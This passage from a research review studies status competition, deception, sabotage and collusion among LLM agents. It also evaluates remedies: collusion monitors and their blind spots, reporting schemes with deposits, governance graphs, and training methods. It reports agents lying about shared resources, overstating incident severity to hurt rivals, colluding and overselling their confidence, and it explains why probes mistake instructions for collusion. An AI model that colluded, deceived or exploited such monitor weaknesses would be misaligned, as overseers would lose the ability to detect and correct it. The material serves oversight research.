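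Measured inequality depends on which agents are included. Venkatesh and Cui calculated the top agents' share for the whole team and for active agents only. If 50 of 100 agents do nothing and the other 50 contribute equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 for the whole team but zero for the active agents. A few accounts can also have a large effect on the coefficient. When Price and colleagues removed 16 of Moltbook's roughly 15,000 active accounts, the Gini for upvotes fell from 0.992 to 0.837.

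An operator needs a measure of centrality to identify the leaders, and different measures identify different agents. Price and colleagues ranked accounts by how actively they commented on prominent posts, and then by how much their own posts attracted active commenters. The two top-20 lists had no account in common. One of the most prominent accounts received comments from 288 others but commented on the posts of only 12, so a monitor that counted outgoing messages would have missed it. The ranking also has to last, and the daily rankings that Li and colleagues calculated for Moltbook did not.

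Comparing centrality with ability shows whether the leaders are the best agents. Hashemi and colleagues could make a similar comparison for songs because some of their agents chose without seeing what was popular. For agents, an operator could give each one the same tasks to do alone, then compare its score with its centrality in the group. A large gap would suggest that luck, a title or a confident style made an agent the leader. But a solo test doesn't measure how well an agent coordinates others, which may be a good reason for its central position. There will also be no gap if the leader is the most able agent, even if it takes more than its share.

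### Deference

Swapping two agents' titles is the most direct test of deference to rank. An operator can save a conversation after both agents have given their first answers, then replay the next step many times with the original titles and many times with the titles swapped. The evidence and the first answers stay the same, so a consistent difference in which agent defers must come from the titles.

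Swapping agents' titles doesn't detect informal rank, because an agent may defer to a familiar name or a high reputation score instead. The operator can swap or hide those too, but has to suspect them first. The swap also doesn't show whether deference did any harm. To measure that, the operator needs to include some questions with known answers and count how often agents abandon a correct answer for a senior partner's wrong one.

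### Extraction

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* measures extraction by dividing what the leader takes in each round by what the other agents left, then averaging over the rounds. Suppose a pool holds $120 and three peasants take $15 each. A king that takes $15 of the remaining $75 has an extraction rate of 20%. If the peasants take $30 each, the same $15 is half of what remains, so the leader's rate can rise because the others took more.

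Comparing what each agent takes with an equal sustainable share avoids this problem. Because whatever is left doubles, each of the four agents can sustainably take an eighth of the pool, which is $15 when the pool holds $120 and $7.50 when it holds $60. The paper reports the percentage of decisions above this limit. This shows how often agents overused the pool but not by how much, so a king that takes $18 counts the same as one that takes $75.

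Across the 11 models, the leader's extraction rate had a strong negative correlation with how long the pool survived (r = −0.86). The paper concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines whether the resource survives. But some of this correlation is arithmetic, since taking a larger share leaves less to regrow. The leader's rate also can't explain every collapse. GPT-5's kings and bosses took almost the same share, yet the pool collapsed only under the kings, so the difference may lie in what the other agents took.

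Outside a game, the operator may not know how much of a shared resource each agent can sustainably use. An agent that uses twice the average computing budget may be taking resources that other agents need, or it may have the hardest task.

### Deception

Researchers usually measure deception as the gap between an agent's statements and the record. Seyedin and colleagues compared promised with actual contributions in a public goods game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compared the pool the king announced with the real one.

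Other agents can sometimes tell when the king's figure is false. In a separate test in the paper, models saw the previous pool and everyone's takings and had to judge whether the king's new figure was accurate. GPT-4o-mini was right in 6% of cases and o4-mini in all of them. But o4-mini's ability to spot a false figure didn't protect the group, as its pools still lasted an average of only 1.2 rounds under a king that could lie.

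A gap between what an agent promises and what it does isn't always deception, since the agent may have changed its plan for a good reason. The measure also misses promises too vague to check and true statements chosen to mislead.

### Sabotage

Kanchi detected sabotage with a fixed rule instead of asking another model to judge the agents' behaviour. The rule flags an action if the system permitted it and it changed a resource that belonged to another agent. Ownership comes from a written record of who is responsible for what, so the software never has to infer a motive. Each log entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, which makes later tampering visible. When Kanchi replayed the logs, the rule classified every episode the same way as before.

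The rule detects interference, which is not quite the same as sabotage. It would flag an agent that repairs a rival's broken job but miss one that withholds a useful note or gets ahead by misreporting its own work. In Kanchi's security setting, the most severe incident took priority. Even when safeguards blocked all direct interference, agents overstated the severity of their own incidents five times in 240 episodes, and once this made the rival miss its deadline. Kanchi could identify these cases because each incident had a correct severity on record. An operator would need an independent way to check severity.

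Missing logs can also lead to undercounting. During an outage, Kanchi's software deleted the partial logs of crashed episodes before retrying those episodes, so the published counts may omit some interference.

### Auditing a coalition

Collusion is harder to detect because each member's actions can look reasonable on their own. Nakamura and colleagues audit both a suspected coalition's actions and its messages. To audit actions, they calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If two members have regrets of 1 and 3 and two outsiders have regrets of 4 and 6, the advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. To audit messages, they use a model to rate them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

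Measures of what agents say and measures of what they do often disagree, because agents can plan to collude without doing it, or gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. Across 19 models, changes in the two were only weakly correlated (r = −0.24 with ordinary instructions). Monitoring the group's total output can also miss collusion. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies could favour themselves with little drop in total output.

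Regret can miss the harm a coalition does to outsiders, because it holds everyone else's choices fixed. If a coalition takes the only two good jobs, an outsider left with a bad one has zero regret, because nothing better was available to it. The auditor must also know in advance the reward for every possible choice and who is in the coalition. Ten agents can form 1,012 different coalitions of two to nine members, and an auditor who tested them all would find some that looked suspicious by chance.

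### Groups that look like colluders

Monitors that use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, seemed to avoid many of these problems. On an earlier benchmark, NARCBench, a probe separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But all the colluders had instructions to collude and none of the honest agents did, so the probe could have succeeded just by recognising the instruction.

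In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added groups that resemble colluders. Committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents discussed for four rounds, then voted between the option the evidence supported and a target option that colluders would want.

| Group | What some members received | Discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | A secret instruction to push the target option, usually with a private channel | 1,000 |
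| Honest coordinators | A private instruction and channel, but with an honest motive | 600 |
| Refusers | The colluders' instruction, plus a note that they had decided not to follow it | 300 |
| Open preference | A preference for the target option that they could disclose | 150 |
| Cost pressure | Nothing, but the chair publicly favoured the target option on cost | 150 |
| Ordinary committees | Nothing | 700 |

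Mohsin and Rahman scored monitors by how often they rated a random colluder above a random innocent agent, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained in the published way scored 0.46 when the innocent agents were refusers and 0.60 when they were honest coordinators. A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of ordinary agents. Both monitors mostly detected whether an agent had received an instruction rather than whether it had followed it.

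A probe trained with the look-alikes as innocent examples caught 86% of collusion attempts while raising false alarms in 1% of innocent groups. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the text and ran the probe again, its score for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. They trained another probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it. This probe still scored 0.73 without the instruction, so it detected something about the decision itself, but it caught only 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

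The timing of the test also matters. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the target option scored 0.990 on successful collusion, but it can only be used after the vote. Language models that judged the public conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

A fair test should score monitors before the outcome is known and include failed attempts. It also needs innocent agents that received the same instruction as the colluders, a second run without the instruction, and a trivial baseline. One such baseline, a classifier that used only message length, speaking order, message count and committee size, scored 0.883 against ordinary agents but 0.542 against refusers. The usual comparison with ordinary agents is therefore nearly solvable without any information about the model's internal activity.

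Even a monitor that passes these tests may not detect collusion that agents were never instructed to carry out. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to conversations from Shi and colleagues' game, in which agents drift into accepting each other's unchecked work. The probe did no better than guessing. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing. Each monitor in the study's main comparison missed some of the collusion.

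### How many alarms are right

A probe with a high score can also raise many false alarms. In one test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so no prompt mentioned it. The probe scored 0.995, but at its usual threshold it raised false alarms in 21% of one set of innocent groups and 28% of another.

False alarms matter more when collusion is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 groups collude, and a monitor flags 90% of them but also 5% of the 9,800 honest groups. It flags 180 colluding groups and 490 honest ones, so only about 27% of its 670 alarms are correct.

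| Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 86% | 1% | 172 | 98 | 64% |
| 45% | 1% | 90 | 98 | 48% |
| 86% | 4% | 172 | 392 | 30% |

The second and third rows use the rates of Mohsin and Rahman's two probes. About a third of the groups in their benchmark were colluding, so 98% of the stronger probe's alarms would have been correct. If only 2% of groups were colluding, 64% of its alarms would be correct. The last row shows why the threshold needs checking on each new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe from committee votes to code review, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. When they moved it from code review to committee votes, the rate rose to 4%.

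A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first. Applied to the 670 alarms in the first row, another monitor with the same error rates would keep 162 of the correct ones and about 25 of the false ones, so 87% of the remaining alarms would be right. However, 38 of the 200 colluding groups would go undetected, up from 20. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a similar process among competition regulators, who screen large numbers of prices and bids for suspicious patterns, then audit the cases that stand out. Two monitors that use the same messages will often make the same mistakes, so the second check should draw on different evidence, such as who gained.

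### Early warning

Data on a whole population might reveal trouble before any single group triggers an alarm. Near some tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose disagreement among agents follows

dₜ₊₁ = a dₜ + noise

where d is the distance from the usual level and a is the fraction that remains one step later. The variance of d is then the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and each value becomes more like the one before (higher autocorrelation). *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives these two signals as warnings that coordination is about to break down. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang and colleagues used the autocorrelation of population changes to compare how close their simulated towns were to a tipping point.

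Warning signals such as rising variance or autocorrelation would probably be unreliable in practice. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that systems with strong feedback collapse abruptly, without these signals. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable activity can mask the signal if the measured quantity isn't the one becoming unstable. An operator tracking the number of messages could therefore miss a growing dispute over the budget. A field test on honey bees, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), found the signals of little use. A falling average was a more direct sign of collapse, but it also occurred in colonies that survived.

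Counting how many agents adopt a harmful strategy may be more useful. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models such a strategy as an infection that starts with one agent and spreads to others, some of which recover. In this kind of model, the strategy spreads if each adopter passes it to more than one other agent before dropping it. The paper cites an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion that found about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Investigators counted them afterwards, but an operator who knew about the board could have watched the number grow. However, a danger level measured in a small test may not apply to a larger system. *WolfSociety* (2026) finds that the number of harmful agents needed to collapse a simulated financial market depends on the size of the population.

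Operators can also test single agents to try to forecast how a population will behave. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an LLM agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population, whereas people may not. An operator could measure how much more often an agent consults a popular peer than an equally good but unknown one, then simulate whether a thousand such agents would come to rely on a few leaders. The operator would have to repeat the measurement whenever the agents' model or instructions changed, and as the agents built up memories of one another.

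## Incentives and institutions that counter status competition

An operator who finds agents competing for rank can change their rewards, limit what they can do or retrain them. One simple change is to narrow the gap between prizes, which reduces the incentive for sabotage. Rewarding agents for sharing information nearly tripled o3's output in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, though hiding the standings had mixed effects. But when an operator must choose two of six candidates, agents with that information still have an incentive to oversell themselves.

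### Overselling to get chosen

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents oversell. Six agents each produced a candidate result for a web search and stated the probability that it was relevant. A coordinator used the two candidates with the highest stated probabilities. The researchers held each agent's candidate, evidence and initial confidence constant, then asked the same model to restate its confidence under different payoffs.

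| What the agent could gain from | Change in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Being selected and being accurate | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The reward for accuracy in the last row came from a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives an agent its best average score when it reports what it believes. Zhou and colleagues used the Brier score,

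S = 1 − (r − y)²

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the candidate turns out to be relevant and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is q loses (r − q)² on average by reporting r instead.

This loss is tiny for small lies. Suppose selection is worth 0.1 and an agent's honest report would fall 0.05 short of the cutoff. Exaggerating by just over 0.05 loses the agent only about 0.0025, so it gains by lying. Multiplying the score by 100 raises the loss to 0.25, which is enough to deter this agent, but one that is 0.03 short would still lose only about 0.09. An agent close enough to the cutoff gains by lying however heavily the operator weights accuracy.

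In compensated scoring, which the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, the operator deducts from each selected agent's payoff exactly what selection is worth to that agent. An agent's report then affects its payoff only through its accuracy score, so the agent does best by reporting honestly.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, audited pivot scoring, keeps this deduction and adds two terms. A selected agent earns the value of its candidate if an audit finds it relevant. The method also subtracts a pivot charge, which is the value the other agents could have contributed without that agent minus the value they contribute now. For example, suppose there is one place, worth 1, and a rival reports 0.7. An agent that believes its own candidate has a 0.5 chance of being relevant can take the place by reporting 0.71. It then earns 0.5 on average from the audit but has a pivot charge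 of 0.7, so the two terms together lose it 0.2 on average. It also loses about 0.04 on accuracy, which is all it would lose under compensated scoring. The extra penalty is therefore larger for false reports that do more harm to the group.

To save resources, the operator can audit a random few candidates instead of all of them and scale up the payments that depend on audits. At an audit rate of 10%, each audited result counts ten times. This keeps the average payment the same, but the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing, and the operator audited nobody in over half of the rounds.

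In a separate test, a calculator showed the models the average payoff of every report they could make, and they chose one.

| Scoring method | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Selections that matched honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both methods with compensation worked well, and the simpler one led to the right selection more often. But the models only had to find the highest number on a list. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either method without the calculator, so we don't know whether agents would become honest after reading a description of the rules.

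The operator also has to know what selection is worth to an agent. When the assumed value was wrong by 5%, the selections matched honest reports in 46.5% of simulated cases with audited pivot scoring and about 15% with compensated scoring. The researchers set this value themselves in the experiment, but in a working system, selection might also bring future jobs or a better reputation, whose value is harder to estimate. The method also doesn't deal with agents that coordinate their reports.

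### Paying agents to report collusion

Paying members to betray a colluding group can make collusion unstable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed such a scheme for robots and other physical agents controlled by language models. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. A member of a colluding group can pay a second deposit to report the others anonymously. The manager then checks whether the accused behave as the report predicted. If they do, the reporter receives their honesty deposits; otherwise, it loses its second deposit.

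Each part of the scheme answers a different problem, and Liu and colleagues removed most of them to see what happened.

| Part | Problem without it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty deposit | Colluders have nothing to lose | All three models always colluded |
| Reward | Members have no reason to report | GPT-5.4's collusion rose from 53% to 67% with a deposit of 500 |
| Anonymity | The group can punish whoever reports it | DeepSeek-V3.2's collusion rose from 63% to 85% with a deposit of 1,000 |
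| Reporting deposit | False accusations are free | Not tested |

Reporters need anonymity because colluders can set up their own deposit scheme, in which each member pays the group a sum that it loses if it reports the collusion. Liu and colleagues therefore use ring signatures, which prove that some member of a set signed a message without revealing which one. Rewards go to a one-time address, and a program on a blockchain holds the money so that the manager can't keep it. Reports made after the damage earn nothing, so an agent can't profit from collusion and then collect the reward.

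The first ablation does not isolate the effect of the honesty deposits, because rewards come from the deposits and removing them removes the rewards too. In the second ablation, which removed the rewards, DeepSeek's collusion rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. This is odd because a larger penalty should deter a profit-seeking agent more.

The theory also requires much larger deposits than Liu and colleagues used. Suppose two colluders split all M tasks evenly, with a profit of u per task. Each earns Mu/2 by colluding but only one deposit by reporting the other, so the deposit must be at least Mu/2. With 1,000 tasks that pay 100 each and cost nothing to do, the minimum is 50,000, about seven times what an honest agent earned in the whole simulation. Liu and colleagues recommend at least 2,000, which brought collusion close to zero in most of their tests. Either these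 models are easier to deter than the theory assumes, or the colluders took far fewer than all the tasks.

False accusations may be a bigger problem. An agent that falsely accuses four others risks one deposit to win four, so it gains on average if the manager believes it more than one time in five. Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest and almost never believes a false accusation. This is optimistic, because collusion monitors can raise many false alarms.

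It is also unclear how readily agents would report others. In the main simulation, the researchers fixed the number of reporters in advance, so the results show the payments work as intended but not that agents would choose to report. In a small physical test, two robot arms competed for blocks while a robot car could get in their way. Without the scheme, the car invited each arm to bid for it to obstruct the other. When the scheme was in place, the models declared they would not collude, and several offered to report others.

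### Which human remedies survive copying

Liu and colleagues' scheme resembles the leniency programmes that competition authorities offer to cartels. The first firm to confess escapes punishment, so every member must worry that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* considers how well such tools would work on AI agents. It reports no experiments of its own, but it identifies two important differences: operators can copy or alter agents at almost no cost, and many agents share a model.

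Agents are easy to copy, which weakens any tool that depends on a lasting identity, such as a ban, a reputation score or the threat of future punishment. A developer whose agent loses its standing can change 1% of its parameters and redeploy it with a clean record. Deposits should work better than reputations here, since each new copy has to pay again. Another option is to penalize the agent's owner, who is harder to replace.

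A shared model makes it easier for agents to settle on the same collusive strategy without communicating. It may also weaken the race to confess, because an agent that expects its copies to reason as it does has less reason to fear that one of them will confess first. Monitoring results also become harder to interpret, because nearly identical bids from two firms would give a regulator reason to be suspicious, but two copies of one model might submit such bids without coordinating.

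Monitoring and market design otherwise carry over fairly well from people to agents. Platforms can log every message and action, which no competition authority can do with people. They can use sealed bids, delay information about rivals' choices or keep introducing new agents. But these measures make honest cooperation harder, and they can undermine one another. For instance, changing agents' names every round would break up partnerships but also erase the record that a reputation system needs. Using different models may help, but mixing a large and a small model barely reduced prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

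*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* also warns that agents could take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect rewards. Liu and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem because it pays the reporter from the other members' deposits, so the group as a whole gains nothing.

### Fines for firms that divide a market

Sanctions can also work without informers if the signs of collusion are public. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026) using a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models each made two products over many rounds. Lin and colleagues (2024) had reported that such firms divide the market without exchanging messages, each making mostly one product.

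The remedy was a governance graph, a published list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it between them. A firm starts out active. If software keeps finding signs of market division, the firm is first warned, then fined and finally suspended, and it can return to active status through good behaviour or the passage of time. The software can impose only the penalties on the list, and it logs every step. It doesn't alter the firms' decisions. For the penalties to deter a selfish firm, they must satisfy

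p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that the software catches the firm, S is what the penalty costs the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 and the software catches it one time in four, the penalty must cost at least 400.

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% with the graph, across 90 runs in each condition. The average collusion score, on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. But firms under the graph also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it, so the fines may not explain the whole effect. In Yang and colleagues' market, penalties for lying barely changed merchants' behaviour until a note drew attention to the penalties.

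A more serious problem is that the scale doesn't account for what buyers pay. It compares how unevenly the firms split the products with how they would split them under ordinary competition. The table applies the scale to three outcomes, using the demand curve from Lin and colleagues' experiment and assuming that each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

| Each firm's output (cheaper / dearer product) | Price | Profit per firm | Rating |
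|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 / 26.7 (ordinary competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 | No evidence of collusion |
| 80 / 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | Severe collusion |
| 30 / 30 | 70.0 | 1,500 | No evidence of collusion |

The second row is close to the split that Lin and colleagues often saw. It gets the worst rating even though buyers pay less than under ordinary competition and the firms earn slightly less. In the third row, the firms cut their output, raise the price and earn more, but their rating shows no problem. The governance graph clearly reduced market division, but these ratings can't show whether buyers benefited. A regulator that watched only for market division might also push firms towards the behaviour in the third row.

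### Refusing harmful actions or punishing them

An agent that faces a fine can still choose to do harm and pay the fine. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared punishing harmful actions with making them impossible in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They rebuilt Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues' simulated town, with ten agents that all ran on Grok. Grok's original town had been among the most violent.

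In some towns, software blocked punching, intimidation, theft and arson before they took effect. In others, agents could report a crime, and the offender received a sanction if the report was proven. Proof came either from a signed record of every action or from witnesses, with success rates taken from police statistics in New South Wales. At first agents had to visit the police station to report a crime, but in a later study they could report it from anywhere.

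| Rules | Crimes, reports at the police station (five runs of three days) | Crimes, reports from anywhere (five runs of two days) |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | – |
| Punishment, witness proof | 267 | 154 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 118 |
| Refusal | 0 | – |

Few agents went to the police station to report crimes, so the first comparison hardly tested punishment. When agents could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of these reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. Crime was lower with the signed record in four of five pairs of runs.

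The typical offender committed another crime within one game hour of a sanction, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions didn't change its behaviour. The experiment can't show that language models ignore punishment, though, because by the researchers' own rough calculation, an agent still gained more influence from intimidation than it could expect to lose. Each intimidation gained 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Even if every report were proven, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

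The later study was also largely a test of one agent, Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and rewriting that profile might have prevented more crime than any sanction. But when agents have different owners, only an agent's own owner can rewrite its profile. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, which supports Liu and colleagues' case for anonymity.

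Refusal requires that whoever runs the software be trustworthy. In another study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. An honest host prevented all crime, but a host that the researchers scripted to cheat let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against other organisations' agents.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then had each organisation check every action for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's own approved it, and convicting an agent required similar approval. The same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions, though this result follows from the rules rather than from anything the agents did. But only one organisation cheated, and two organisations lying together could apparently still convict an innocent agent of the third.

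The researchers tested software they had designed themselves, though they registered their predictions in advance and published every run. They didn't measure how much useful work might be blocked by refusing actions. Refusal also covers only actions that software can recognise, which leaves out exaggerated claims like those in Kanchi's experiment. When the researchers allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their intimidations and switched to punching.

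### Training agents to keep to a rule

PROVE, the method that Luo and colleagues used to retrain agents in their checking game, rewards verdicts for the evidence behind them. A more obvious approach would be to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty λ for accepting faulty work. But if the partner's work is right with probability p, accepting it unchecked still pays whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

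At the game's p of 0.87, the penalty would have to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward, and at 0.99 more than 196 times. A penalty that works today could therefore fail as agents improve. Under PROVE, accepting work without the log scores worse than rejecting it, whatever p is.

Luo and colleagues also scored the steps that led to a verdict. Each of an agent's private notes, where collusion usually began, received the same score as the agent's next verdict. Steps in an agent's own task earned a reward if its answer was right. Without this task reward, training harmed the agents' ordinary work. After a third of the training, agents trained without it colluded in 25.0% of episodes and solved 80.8% of their tasks, while agents trained with it colluded in 8.3% and solved 86.7%. By the end of training, task success was 86.5%, almost the same as the original model's 87.0%.

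After feedback that a rejection had been wrong, the trained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, down from 78% before training. They acted on such a note in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%.

The training also worked when the partner was untrained, which matters when agents have different owners. In these pairs, the trained agent accepted unchecked work in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner. The untrained partner's rate was 69.0%. An operator can therefore make its own agent's approvals more reliable, but this won't make other operators' agents more reliable.

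PROVE took fewer than 200 training interactions, but an operator needs access to the model's weights to use it. Wiping both agents' memories, which ended collusion in Cahyono's experiment, doesn't require access to the weights but erases everything else the agents have learned. PROVE also needs a rule that software can check, such as a requirement that a complete log arrive, and a rule like "Don't take more than your fair share" is much harder to check. Luo and colleagues trained one model on one game, and they didn't test whether the effect would survive later training that rewards winning, like the training in El and Zou's experiment.

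### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause of the problem | Remedies that address it | Where researchers tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for rank | Smaller prize gaps; compensated or audited pivot scoring | Laboratory games with people; search and database tasks with invented payoffs |
| Profit from collusion | Rewards for reporting, with deposits; governance graphs | Simulated jobs and three robots; a market with two firms |
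| Feedback that rewards breaking a rule | PROVE; memory wipes | A checking game for two agents |
| A prompt that encourages conflict | Refusing harmful actions | A simulated town |
| Accumulated attention | Deficit-Triggered Integration | Coding, planning and reasoning tasks |

Researchers have tested reporting schemes, governance graphs, refusal by shared record and PROVE only in toy settings. They have tested audited pivot scoring and Deficit-Triggered Integration on more realistic tasks, but not in working systems where an agent gains real advantages from being selected.

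Changing incentives that reward agents for outperforming each other doesn't prevent ranks that form by accumulation. If other agents prefer whichever of two identical coding helpers has answered more questions, one helper will become busier than the other. Neither gains anything from being busy, so there is no difference in reward to reduce and no collusion to report. Making them honest about their confidence wouldn't help either, since both would report the same figure and the other agents would keep asking the busier one.

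The operator would have to make past popularity count for less in deciding who gets the next question. One untested way would be to assign some questions at random. Suppose one of two helpers has answered 90 of the first 100 questions. If the operator assigns a fifth of later questions at random, that helper's share of the total would fall to about 70% on average by question 3,200. If the operator assigns half at random, the share would fall to about 57%. But when one helper is better, many questions will go to the worse one.
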